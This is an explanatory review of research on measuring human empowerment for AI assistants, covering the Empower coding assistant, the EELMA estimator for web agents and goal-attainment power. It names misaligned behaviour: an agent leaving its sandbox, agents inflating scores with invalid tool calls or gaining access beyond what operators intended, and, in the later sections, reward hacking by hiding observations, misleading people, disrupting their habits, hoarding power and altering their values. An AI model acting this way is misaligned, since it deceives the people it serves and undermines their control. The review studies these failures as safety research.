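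Small uncertainties also add up. At η = 0.32, a stretch in which every token has a probability of 95% ends after four tokens, even if the programmer had no real choice at any of them. At 99% per token, it ends after 22.

### The argument from predictability to empowerment

Ellis and colleagues connect the algorithm to effective empowerment through an inequality. The effective empowerment of the programmer's next token is the information it carries about the later text:

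I(next token; later text | text so far) = H(next token | text so far) − H(next token | later text, text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far).

The inequality holds because the subtracted entropy can't be negative. A predictable token has low entropy, so its effective empowerment must also be low. When the assistant writes such tokens, the programmer's next action can carry more information. In the example, the programmer's next token would be `total`, which scores 1.74 bits by itself, instead of `len`, which scores 0.07.

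The researchers don't know the programmer's true probabilities, so they substitute the language model's. They also estimate the entropy from a single sample, the token the programmer wrote, and call the result a rough approximation.

In this decision process the bound is exact. No action deletes text, so anyone who sees the later text can identify the token, and the subtracted entropy is zero. Effective empowerment then equals unpredictability because the outcome is defined as the text itself. Choosing between the names `total` and `result` counts as much as choosing between a sum and a maximum, if the two choices are equally hard to predict. If the outcome were what the program does, the choice of name would not count and the bound would be loose.

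Replacing the programmer's probabilities with the model's raises the estimate on average, so it remains an upper bound on average, but it can be too low for a single completion. Suppose that programmers who handle an empty list return `None` nine times in ten and raise an error otherwise. The entropy of that choice is 0.47 bits. The one-sample estimate is 0.15 bits for a program that returns `None` and 3.32 bits for one that raises an error. If the threshold η is 0.32 and no other text adds to the estimate, Empower trains the assistant to write `None` in nine programs out of ten and to stop before the choice in the tenth. The assistant therefore learns mostly to make the choice itself. Because the algorithm keeps stretches with low estimates, it tends to keep those whose estimates are below the entropy.

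The language model that estimates predictability is given only the code, not the problem that the code is meant to solve, so a step that the problem dictates can look like a free choice. The score therefore pools the different goals people might have when writing that code, and a programmer with one definite goal may have far fewer options than it suggests.

### Tests with simulated programmers

The training data consisted of one attempted solution to each of 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. A language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote these solutions, although the method is meant to learn from human text. The same model simulated the human in the main experiment. It received the problem, wrote up to ten tokens at a time and judged each suggestion, for up to 50 rounds. The experiment used 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated benchmark of competitive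 programming, and the researchers counted a success only when the program passed every test.

They compared Empower with assistants fine-tuned to produce the next 10 or 20 tokens, however predictable those were, and with untrained assistants. These are the simulated programmer's success rates:

| Assistant model | Empower | Fine-tuned, 10 tokens | Fine-tuned, 20 tokens | Untrained | Untrained, at most 10 tokens |
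|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 8.6% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 6.2% |

Ellis and colleagues reported an average increase in success of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but their tables imply a smaller one. Averaged over the three assistant models, success roughly doubled, rising by 88% to 117% depending on the baseline and on which model plays the programmer. One comparison comes close to the reported figure, with success rising from 9.7% to 28.2%, or by 191%, for the Llama-3.1-8B assistant with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer. Their ICML 2026 abstract omits the 192% figure. The narrowest lead was for Qwen3-8B with the Llama programmer, at 21.8% against 19.8% for the untrained assistant with short suggestions, a difference of about one standard error.

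The Llama programmer also shows how little acceptance can mean. It accepted 54% to 60% of the short untrained suggestions and only 32% to 49% of Empower's, yet it solved more problems with Empower. To account for effort as well as success, the researchers give each correct program a score of

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

and each incorrect one zero. A correct program for which the programmer read 200 tokens of suggestions and wrote 100 tokens scores 0.93. With Gemma as the programmer, Empower averaged about 0.15 on this measure and no other assistant exceeded 0.09.

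The comparison doesn't include a programmer working alone. The assistants had 8 or 14 billion parameters and the simulated programmer had 27 billion, so the assistants were probably the weaker coders. An assistant that makes suggestions only when its confidence is high could raise the success rate by interfering less, without adding anything the programmer couldn't do. The simulation also suits the method unusually well, because the assistant was trained on programs written by the same model it later assisted. Real people's code will match the training text less closely.

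### A study with 18 people

Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, either tracking a player on a grid with lava squares or simulating a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. After up to 25 minutes without an assistant, participants spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to suggestions of at most 20 tokens. The researchers chose these two because pilot participants tended to prefer them.

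Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. The reported p-value of 0.015 corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives 0.031, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 94%. Seventeen participants said they had to delete less of what it wrote. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

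| Measured in the editor | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The acceptance rate was 31% higher with Empower than with the untrained model (p = 0.0002), and people deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion (p = 0.012). But Empower's suggestions were about half as long, so there was less to delete. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the untrained model. The study had no untrained assistant with equally short suggestions, so participants may simply have preferred an assistant that interrupted less and wrote less.

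Such a preference is useful to anyone building a coding tool, but it doesn't measure control. A programmer might accept every suggestion from an assistant that wrote the whole program correctly, and have nothing left to decide. Each problem also had a fixed specification, so everyone was trying to produce the same behaviour. The study therefore could not show whether people who wanted different programs could still produce them with the assistant.

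In other settings, people may even approve more of interactions that reduce their control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the Claude assistant, looking for interactions that risk giving users a distorted picture of reality or leading them to judge or act against their own values. Users gave higher approval ratings to interactions that carried more of this risk. The finding is a correlation, and it concerns the risk of disempowerment, not confirmed harm. Still, it is a good reason not to treat an assistant's popularity as evidence that it leaves people in control.

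### Measuring the power of language-model agents

Song and colleagues also estimate effective empowerment directly from text, for AI agents that browse websites or call software tools. They want to rate such agents without writing a large set of tasks. Their calculation counts only the language model's actions and treats any person in the conversation as part of the environment, so it measures the agent's power and not its user's.

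Their estimator, EELMA, works from records of what an agent observed and did. A pretrained text encoder and a small network convert each passage into a list of 32 numbers. EELMA then subtracts one contrastive score from another, as ESR does.

The encoder matters because text can describe one situation in many ways. A method that counts exact strings treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. When the researchers had a language model paraphrase the observations in their two test games, direct counting was typically off by 0.30 bits per state in the grid world and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, while EELMA was off by 0.05 and 0.13 bits. A separate comparison in the paper is less favourable to EELMA, whose average estimate for the paraphrased Tower of Hanoi was 0.025 bits, against a true value of 0.295. The evidence that EELMA handles varied wording is therefore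 solid only for the grid world.

Song and colleagues tested four language models as agents on realistic tasks in WebArena, a set of sandboxed copies of websites. On the GitLab, Reddit and shop administration sites, estimated empowerment correlated with task reward at 0.83 to 0.94, though each figure comes from only four models. They found no clear relationship on the shopping site, and suggest that its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was weak, at 0.39, but simpler measures, such as how varied the agent's actions were, reached at most 0.16.

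The exceptions show that varied actions can raise the score even when they don't help complete the task. On the Reddit tasks, one model left the sandbox for outside sites in about 40% of its runs. It received a high score because it reached many different pages, but it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test with three sizes of one model, larger models had higher scores and higher rewards on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, smaller models had higher scores. They invented various invalid tool calls, each of which produced its own error message. Since the error depended on the call, the estimator counted this as influence.

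The same weakness would remain if an analyst treated the user's messages as the actions instead. A user who rephrases a request five times and gets five different wrong answers has affected the later text each time.

In another experiment, the agent had to find a password on another page before it could administer a shop's website. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to detect agents that are gaining more access than their operators intended. An assistant could also raise its own score by taking decisions away from the person it serves. Ellis and colleagues likewise warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent.

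### What people mind giving up

Under both methods, an action's value depends on how hard it is to predict. Like ESR, the estimator for agents scores an action by how much more likely it made the later state. An action the agent takes with probability p can make that state at most 1/p times as likely as it was before the agent chose, so its score can't exceed log₂(1/p) bits. In the password experiment, there were 244 valid entries and 265 invalid ones. If those were the agent's only options, a valid entry could score at most 1.06 bits. For an agent that got the password right 99% of the time, the limit would be 0.014 bits, even though logging in would give it the same powers.

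This property is harmless when the aim is to describe how an agent's varying choices affect what it sees. Empower uses it to decide what to delegate, which requires the further assumption that people don't mind handing over whatever a language model can predict. In their lay summary for ICML, Ellis and colleagues describe training the assistant on text "it is confident every human would write", which leaves the interesting work to the person.

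For code, the assumption is often reasonable. Hardly anyone wants to type closing brackets, and a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion. But the study with 18 people gives it only limited support. Participants accepted only 8% of Empower's suggestions. Some of the others may have come at a bad moment, but a model that had found what everyone would write should have done better. The questionnaire covered how relevant and enjoyable the suggestions were and how often participants deleted them, but not which parts of the program they wanted to write themselves. Answers to that question would test the assumption directly.

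This approach can fail in several ways. A language model predicts what is common in its training text, so people with unusual aims will have more of their decisions made for them. For example, most programs round prices to two decimal places, so the assistant will suggest this, and an accountant who needs fractions of a cent has to notice and reject it. Unpredictable text can also be trivial. Empower would leave the wording of a comment or the name of a variable to the programmer, though many programmers would gladly let the assistant choose both.

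People may also want to write something predictable themselves. A student practises programming loops by typing them. A condolence letter consists largely of phrases anyone could guess, but part of its meaning is that the sender wrote it. One pattern that concerned Sharma and colleagues was assistants scripting entire personal messages, which users then appeared to send word for word. A measure of predictability does not distinguish such a message from boilerplate code.

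The harm from a wrong guess also depends on how the assistant uses the prediction. In an editor, the programmer decides whether to accept a suggestion. Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to assistants that recognise when a person would predictably take an action, and take it for them. Suppose someone confirms 99 out of every 100 requests to delete a file. As with the rarely pressed stop button, their refusals hardly affect the score, even though the requests exist so that they can refuse.

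## Measuring power by the goals a person could attain

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose measuring a person's power by how reliably the person could attain each of many possible goals if they pursued it. This measure, goal-attainment power, includes abilities such as refusing a deletion, however rarely people use them. It is also measured in bits.

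Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, object to channel capacity on the grounds that bits of influence have no clear meaning in terms of reaching goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) repeats the objection. In an extreme example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can activate either a board of seven switches or the routes to the goals. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives them 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment but no way to attain a goal. With the routes open, they can attain any goal with certainty. They choose only which goal to reach and when, or to reach none, so there are 13 possible courses of events and empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore activate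 the switches.

Capacity also doesn't depend on whether people get what they intend. Suppose two buttons each bring about the outcome on their label 90% of the time and otherwise do nothing. If someone secretly swaps the labels, the user never gets the outcome they want. Empowerment stays at 0.9 bits because the buttons still give the user the same influence, even though the user no longer knows how to use it.

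### From goals to a power score

A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which a lamp is lit. C(s, g) is the person's capability to attain goal g from state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if s already belongs to g,

C(s, g) = 0 if everything ends in s without attaining g,

C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)] otherwise.

The average E is over chance events, the behaviour of the assistant and other people, and what this person would do if they wanted g. The discount factor γ reduces the value with each step of waiting. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of finding a key in the first step and can then open a door in the second. At γ = 0.99, their capability is 0.99 once they have the key and 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.88 before they look for it.

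The person's power combines these values over all the goals they might have:

Power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

A person who can attain k goals with certainty, and no others, has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so unreliable capabilities count for less. If ζ = 2 and we ignore the discount, the lamp switch that misfires 10% of the time gives log₂(0.9² + 0.9²) = 0.70 bits.

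Unlike effective empowerment, this measure can distinguish a door that someone never uses out of habit from one that is locked, because the unlocked door still adds to their power. Likewise, an emergency stop button keeps its full value even if nobody ever presses it.

### Why the formula has this form

In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive the power formula from seven axioms:

- The names of the goals don't matter, and a higher capability for any goal means more power. Goals that are equally attainable in two states don't affect which state ranks higher, and adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. Power must therefore depend on a sum with one term per goal.
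- Delaying all goals equally doesn't change the ranking of two states. This makes each term a power of C.
- Taking capability from a less attainable goal and adding it to a more attainable one increases power. This requires ζ to be greater than 1.
- When two situations don't affect each other, their power adds up. This leads to the logarithm.

The preference for reliability is the most contestable of these. At ζ = 2, a person who can attain either of two goals 70% of the time scores log₂(0.49 + 0.49), or −0.03 bits. Someone who is certain to attain one goal and can't attain the other scores zero. An assistant maximizing this score would therefore impose one outcome rather than offer a choice that works 70% of the time. The choice scores higher only if it works more than about 71% of the time.

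The argument for setting ζ at exactly 2 is also fairly weak. With that setting, a person has −log₂ k bits of power when chance alone picks one of k outcomes, and log₂ k bits when they have complete control. Heitzig and Potham find this symmetry natural, but it appears only when they count final outcomes alone. To do that, they drop their own requirement that every state belong to at least one goal, under which the person has always attained something and power is never negative.

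More than one formula satisfies the axioms for capability, and the researchers say they chose the simplest. Discounting also conflicts slightly with the axiom about adding up power. If a person is certain to attain each of two unrelated goals in one step, each goal has a capability of 0.99. The proof multiplies these to get 0.98 for attaining both, but the person attains both in the same step, so the recursion gives 0.99.

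### When more options mean less power

An assistant that maximised capacity would offer as many distinct options as possible. Heitzig and Potham show that goal-attainment power can favour a shorter menu because people make mistakes. In their example, each of k options attains a different goal, and the person chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to β times its value. The option they want has a value of 1 and the others 0, so they choose correctly with probability

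e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

The coefficient β measures how rational they are. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, and without discounting, the results are as follows.

| Options | Chance of choosing correctly | Goal-attainment power (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 | 5.64 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

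Power peaks at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is 19 here. Beyond that, the extra mistakes reduce power more than the extra goals increase it. At ζ = 1, power would have no peak and would level off at 4.3 bits.

The best menu length is very sensitive to β. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham suggested values from 3 to 7 for people who typically err between 0.1% and 5% of the time. At β = 7, the best menu has about 1,100 options. The best length also depends on the kind of mistakes people make. If someone chose wrongly 10% of the time whatever the menu's length, power would keep rising with every added option. Real menus probably fall between these two cases, since a traveller can find one station among hundreds in an alphabetical list but might struggle with the same names in random order.

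Information measures can also show this effect if they account for the person's mistakes. For the same menu, the mutual information between the person's goal and the outcome peaks at 1.45 bits with nine options and falls to 0.48 bits with 100. Capacity keeps rising because it assumes the person uses the options as well as possible, whereas the other two measures use a model of what the person would do.

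### Asking before acting

Human error can also give an assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants either A or B, and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The assistant commits itself to acting only after receiving the same answer k times in a row. If the answers differ, the person starts again. Each answer takes one step, so their capability to get what they want is

γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / [1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)],

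where ε is the error rate. At γ = 0.99, the capability is 0.891 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once for confirmation and 0.958 if it asks twice. It therefore asks once. A maximiser of ordinary capacity would have no reason to ask, and one that discounted later outcomes would obey at once.

With the same numbers, the 2025 paper's calculation implies instead that the assistant should ask twice. It leaves out the time taken by the final, successful round of answers, which the 2026 formula includes, so it underestimates how long asking takes.

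This result offers limited reassurance about important decisions. At a 1% error rate, obeying at once scores slightly higher (0.9801) than asking once (0.9796), but the calculation treats playing the wrong song and deleting the only copy of a file as equal failures to attain the goal. It also assumes that the assistant considers only the person's present power. An assistant that also valued their later power would have another reason to delay an irreversible action, since the person could still change their mind in the meantime.

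### How the measure compares with capacity

For a single choice, Heitzig and Potham prove that power is at least as high as channel capacity if the person is fully rational, every possible outcome is a separate goal, and ζ = 1. For the misfiring lamp switch, power is then log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits, compared with a capacity of 0.53 bits. When the result of every action is certain, power and capacity are equal.

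For each outcome, the proof takes the highest probability that any action gives it. These probabilities add up to a number Z, and power is log₂ Z. Dividing each probability by Z produces a reference distribution. No action can make any outcome more than Z times as likely as this distribution does, so no action's divergence from it exceeds log₂ Z. Capacity can't exceed the largest of these divergences, so it can't exceed power.

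With ζ above 1, the guarantee covers only a lower figure, the maximum of

I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) H(S′ | A).

This subtracts a penalty for uncertainty that remains once the action is known. At ζ = 2, the figure for the lamp is 0.06 bits, well below the power of 0.70 bits. None of this holds for people who make mistakes, as the menu example shows. The researchers conjecture that similar inequalities hold for sequences of choices.

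Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that people who can usually attain whichever goal they pursue must have some minimum empowerment, provided the goals exclude one another and are equally likely. An observer can usually infer such a person's goal from the outcome, so the outcome carries information about the goal, and that information can't exceed the person's empowerment. With two goals and a 90% success rate for each, the minimum is 0.53 bits. High empowerment doesn't guarantee that people can attain their goals, however. Swapping the labels on two buttons leaves the information intact but reduces the person's capability to zero.

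### What the measure needs instead of logged actions

Measuring goal-attainment power requires a model of the world, a list of possible goals and a model of how people behave when they pursue each one. It doesn't require a record of the person's actions.

Measuring power by attainable goals avoids listing every sequence of actions. For the taxi with 500 states and six actions, treating every state as a goal takes about 500 × 500 × 6 = 1.5 million small calculations per step. Twenty steps take 30 million, compared with the 3.7 × 10¹⁵ action sequences in the open-loop calculation of capacity. The result also allows for reactions to events along the way. The saving applies only when there are few enough states to list, which rules out most text.

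The recursion uses the world model's predictions about actions the person has never tried. If the model wrongly represents a locked door as open, the estimate of the person's power will include a goal they can't reach. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, leading to "wishful thinking" about people's power.

Every goal counts equally, so the score depends on how finely someone divides the goals. Listing "drink tea" once adds at most one term to the sum, whereas listing it for each of forty mugs can add up to forty. To avoid choosing a list, Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every possible state as a goal. In their simplest version, each state includes the whole history that led to it. But this brings back the problem they set out to solve. If every complete three-step history counts as a goal, the board of switches offers 512 attainable goals,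 or 9 bits, while the useful routes offer 13, or 3.70 bits. The routes score higher only if someone has already decided that the switches don't matter.

Weights could make some goals count more than others. Heitzig and Potham also consider an assistant that gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have, combining empowerment with goal inference. This would make the score more relevant to the individual but would bring back the risk of guessing their goals wrongly.

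An assistant whose behaviour model overestimates a person's rationality will offer them too many options. If it assumes a rationality of β = 3 when the person's true β is 2, it offers 19 options and leaves them with 0.69 bits of power. Six options would give them 1.09 bits.

The model must also represent what people know. In one example from 2025, a person can press either of two buttons to make the assistant do task A or task B. If the assistant labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a fully rational person has 1 bit of power. If it secretly plans a response to each button, the person can only guess, and their power is −1 bit at ζ = 2. Capacity is 1 bit in both cases because each button has a consistent effect.

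In the 2025 paper's model, people expect the worst action that the assistant hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage the assistant to make commitments, not for realism. It may be useful for training, but it makes the score a poor estimate of the power someone has in practice. The 2026 version instead takes a behaviour model as given, so the score's accuracy depends on whoever supplies that model.

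### Algorithms and a gridworld test

For a small world in which no state can recur, the 2025 method computes everything exactly by working backwards from the final states. Larger worlds require learning, in two phases:

1. For each possible goal, the program learns how a person would pursue it. Its model combines habits with imperfectly rational choices.
2. With that behaviour fixed, it learns how often the person would attain each goal, how much power this gives them, and what the assistant should do to increase it.

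The researchers expect the first phase to converge to a stable answer but are less sure about the second. The assistant's behaviour changes the person's capabilities, which in turn determine how the assistant should behave. When states can recur, the equations may also have more than one solution, so the same person in the same world could receive different scores.

The method was tested in one small grid, using tables instead of neural networks. A locked door stood between a simulated person and a goal that the assistant didn't know, so the assistant treated every open cell as a possible goal. ζ was set to 2 and the discount factors to 0.99. In all five training runs, the assistant learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

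This shows that the algorithm can find a useful sequence of actions without knowing the person's goal. It is little evidence that the measure is better than empowerment, since opening the door also gives the person more places to choose between. The experiment also had no competing assistant. A menu with too many options or a pair of mislabelled buttons would have been a better test, because the two measures give different results in those cases.

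In larger worlds, analysts will have to estimate power from samples. They can draw some goals at random, average C^ζ and multiply by the total number of goals, but this works poorly when few goals are attainable. Suppose a person can attain 100 of a million listed goals with certainty, which gives them 6.6 bits. A random sample of 1,000 goals has about a 90% chance of including none of the 100. If it includes exactly one, the estimate is 10 bits.

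Estimating each capability from a few simulated runs adds another error, because squaring a noisy estimate gives a result that is too high on average. The relative error is largest for goals that people seldom attain. With ten runs per goal, the overwhelming 100-option menu would score about 2.1 bits instead of 1.5, while the 19-option menu would rise only from 2.4 to 2.5. Multiplying the success rates from two separate sets of runs, instead of squaring one rate, would remove this bias from the sum.

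Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper describes a version with neural networks but reports no results for it. Their 2026 paper leaves scalable estimation and empirical tests to a companion paper, which does not appear to be public yet. Both papers combine the power of several people into a single score, but neither tests the measure with real people.

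## How an assistant can raise the score without giving the person more control

An empowerment estimate can be accurate on recorded data but become misleading once designers train an assistant to raise it. Training favours whatever scores highest, including behaviour that scores well only because of a flaw in the estimate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) discusses many cases of such reward hacking in other AI systems and advises developers to distrust new objectives even after extensive testing.

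The table groups the failures of empowerment scores by the part of the estimate that the assistant exploits. An estimate can also go wrong by counting the assistant's actions as the person's, and whether it has done so depends on where we draw the boundary between the two.

| Part exploited | What the assistant does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variable | Records every keystroke | Follows from the formula |
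| Person's behaviour | Unsettles a habit | Follows from the formula |
| Estimator | Restricts its own observations | Warning by Myers and colleagues |
| Weight of the score | Hovers instead of landing | Observed by Du and colleagues |
| Short horizon | Blocks a path worth taking | Observed in simulation |
| Long horizon | Hoards options | Follows from the formula |
| People's beliefs | Misleads people about one another | Expected by Heitzig and Potham |

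### Making the world record the person's actions

Suppose a person presses 100 keys on a 64-key keyboard, and the outcome is the later state of the whole computer. There are 64¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the typist's empowerment is at most 100 × log₂ 64 = 600 bits. If the keys affect only whether a program runs, it is at most 1 bit. An assistant can raise it to 600 bits by saving every keystroke to a file, because every sequence then leads to a different state, but the typist's influence over the program stays the same.

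A record can also hide unreliability. The lamp switch that misfires 10% of the time gives 0.53 bits. If a sensor stores the switch's position and the outcome includes the sensor's memory, the score rises to 1 bit, though the lamp is no more reliable. Records raise the score especially when the outcome is measured long after the action, because later events tend to erase the action's other effects, while a stored keystroke remains readable.

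Some records give people control. A typist can use an undo history to restore a deleted paragraph, and that history contains much the same information as a keystroke log. The score is the same whether or not anyone can use the record.

Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes a related problem with measuring an agent's influence over what it perceives. In a text-based world, a command that echoes the agent's input would nearly maximise the score, and in a three-dimensional world a mirror would raise it. Cannell proposes measuring influence over the state of the world instead. This makes the mirror matter less, but it doesn't solve the problem of the log, because a file on a disk is part of that state.

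One commenter on the essay imagines an assistant that puts a person in front of a box. The box encrypts the person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Reversible scrambling leaves mutual information unchanged, so the person's empowerment is enormous even though they have no idea what they are choosing. Goal-attainment power would be low here if the model of the person used to calculate it correctly reflected that ignorance.

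An assistant could also raise the score by keeping the person where small differences are easy to make. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent rewarded for the information its actions carry about the next state may stay in a small area with many states to switch between. The paper is discussing the agent's own reward, but the same reasoning explains why an assistant that maximises a person's capacity would offer them oversized menus or a board of useless switches instead of routes to their goals.

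Some of Song and colleagues' agents scored highly by making varied invalid tool calls, although nobody had trained the agents to raise their scores. Training on the score would have rewarded this behaviour.

### Making the person less predictable

Effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the person's actions, an inequality that Ellis and colleagues use to decide which text an assistant should write. An assistant can therefore raise the limit by making the person harder to predict. Suppose someone chooses coffee on 95% of mornings and tea on the rest. The entropy is

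−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits.

If the assistant disrupts the person's habit until they are equally likely to choose either drink, the entropy of their choice rises to 1 bit. When each choice reliably produces the chosen drink, the score rises by as much as the entropy does, 0.71 bits. Capacity stays at 1 bit because both drinks were available all along.

The assistant could raise the score by withholding information. For example, suppose a traveller always takes the next train into town, and a departure board shows which of two platforms it leaves from. The board is part of the state, so the traveller's choice of platform is completely predictable from the state and their effective empowerment is zero. If the assistant switches the board off, the traveller has to guess. Their choice is now unpredictable and still determines which train they board, so the score rises to 1 bit,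 even though they catch the right train only half the time.

The same problem affects good advice. If a person reliably follows a recommendation, their action is predictable from a state that includes the recommendation, and the score falls. Inconsistent advice would keep the score higher. An assistant could learn to give such advice without understanding why it works, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior preceded a high reward.

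### Finding the estimator's errors

Even when the score is defined correctly, the assistant's estimates of it contain errors, and an assistant that picks the state with the highest estimate tends to pick one of those it overestimates most. Suppose an assistant can bring about any of 100 states, and the person has exactly 1 bit of empowerment in each. The errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. The highest estimate will then average 1.5 bits. With 1,000 states, it will average 1.65 bits.

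These errors also hide real improvements. If one of the 100 states offered 1.3 bits and the other 99 still offered 1 bit, the assistant would pick the better state only about 18% of the time. A learned lower bound causes a similar problem when its gap from the true value varies between states.

An assistant might also be able to create errors that raise its score. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could exploit the reward, but they don't describe how. It could do so by hiding part of the present state. Hiding part of the outcome wouldn't work with a perfectly trained estimator, because discarding information about the outcome can't increase mutual information. At the station, the assistant could leave the departure board on and point its own camera elsewhere. Without the board in view, the traveller seems equally likely to choose either platform,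 and the choice determines where they end up, so the estimate rises from 0 to 1 bit. In this version, the traveller neither gains nor loses anything.

Similarly, an assistant that stopped observing the sky could credit people with wetting the streets by putting up umbrellas.

Errors in a learned model can influence where an assistant leads people. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which uses empowerment to encourage an agent to explore, suggests that modelling errors may draw the agent to states where its actions make the outcome less certain. This can help an explorer, since each visit provides data that may correct the model. An assistant with the same tendency would take a person into situations it models badly. The decoder used by Gregor and colleagues instead undervalued unfamiliar places, so the direction of the error depends on the estimator.

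### Hovering instead of landing

In *AvE*, increasing the weight of the variance bonus made the Lunar Lander copilot concentrate more on stability. When the weight was too high, the copilot could prevent landing by hovering.

A copilot that hovers collects the bonus at every step, while landing earns a single reward and ends the round. As an invented example, suppose that landing is worth 100 points more than running out of time, a round lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the variance while hovering is 1. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, hovering for the whole round scores higher than landing at once when the bonus's weight exceeds 0.1.

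In one recorded flight, the copilot trained without the bonus swung the craft left while the player was trying to go right, so the bonus wasn't the only cause of overriding. But the bonus didn't reward the other copilot for leaving the player in charge, since the rollouts bypassed the copilot.

Even if the rollouts had included the copilot, the copilot might not have landed the craft. A craft that has landed has fewer places left to go, so the copilot could keep the score high by letting the player steer freely in the air and blocking only the last metre of the descent. Landing gives up options to achieve something the player wants, and a score that counts only options leaves out that benefit.

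### How far ahead the assistant should look

An assistant with a short planning horizon may treat a temporary loss of options as harmful. In Cannell's account of the experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues, such an assistant blocked another agent from entering a tunnel because the agent would have had few choices inside, even though there was a large reward at the end. With a long enough horizon, the assistant moved out of the way.

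Cannell argues that over a long enough horizon, an AI that raises people's empowerment will do roughly what they want, whatever that is. Health, knowledge, wealth and influence help with nearly any long-term goal. The best plans for different goals therefore begin in much the same way, and he says that empowerment estimates this common path directly. An AI could follow it without a detailed model of human values, in which errors would compound as people's values changed. He writes the claim roughly as follows:

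best plan for Σ βᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ best plan for Σ βᵗ V(wₜ), as β approaches 1.

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t, P measures the person's power in it, V measures how much the person values it, and β is the discount factor. If the claim holds, optimising a proxy is much less worrying than usual, because it leads to the same actions as pursuing the person's real goals.

The essay doesn't prove this. Cannell refers to existing theorems on convergence and says convergence holds for a wide class of values. He also cites experiments in which agents maximising empowerment escaped predators, used keys and learned to play games. These experiments provide limited support, since success in such environments mostly requires staying alive and mobile.

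Even if the plans begin with the same actions, they may not determine when to stop accumulating power. Suppose savings grow by 5% a year, and the value of spending them is proportional to the amount. With a yearly discount factor of β, waiting another year multiplies the discounted value by 1.05β. At β = 0.95, this factor is slightly below 1, so spending immediately is best. At β = 0.97, it is above 1, so waiting another year always gives a higher discounted value and the person never spends anything. The plan for maximising spending then matches the plan for maximising wealth at every step, and the person gets no benefit from the money.

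Charlie Steiner, a critic of the essay, raises the same concern about power in general. An AI designed to make people powerful would oppose them using up their power, and might try to persuade or alter them until they wanted power for its own sake. Cannell accepts that a long-term objective favours saving power. He suggests matching the AI's discount rate to a human one, or using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. The word "almost" in his title refers to the short-term values, which he expects to be easier to learn.

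With this compromise, the assistant again has to infer what people want, and someone has to choose where the short term ends. Another commenter points out that a cut-off set too early makes the assistant short-sighted, while one set too late leads it to stop people from spending their money. Cannell replies that death already limits how far ahead a person's empowerment extends, and that much apparent spending exchanges one kind of empowerment for another, as when someone pays for a submarine trip and gains knowledge and a good story. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is an exception.

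The critics also doubt that an empowering AI would leave people's values alone. One asks about an AI that spends Monday either earning money for someone or making them hungrier for power. Both could leave the person with more resources from Tuesday onwards, and the commenter can't see how the formula would treat the two cases differently. Cannell answers that a superhuman AI could create wealth more effectively by itself than by changing people. He also argues that measuring someone's future empowerment requires them to remain the same person. The first answer depends on which method is easier, and that could change. Steiner replies to the second answer that the AI would treat identity as a constraint and change everything the constraint allowed.

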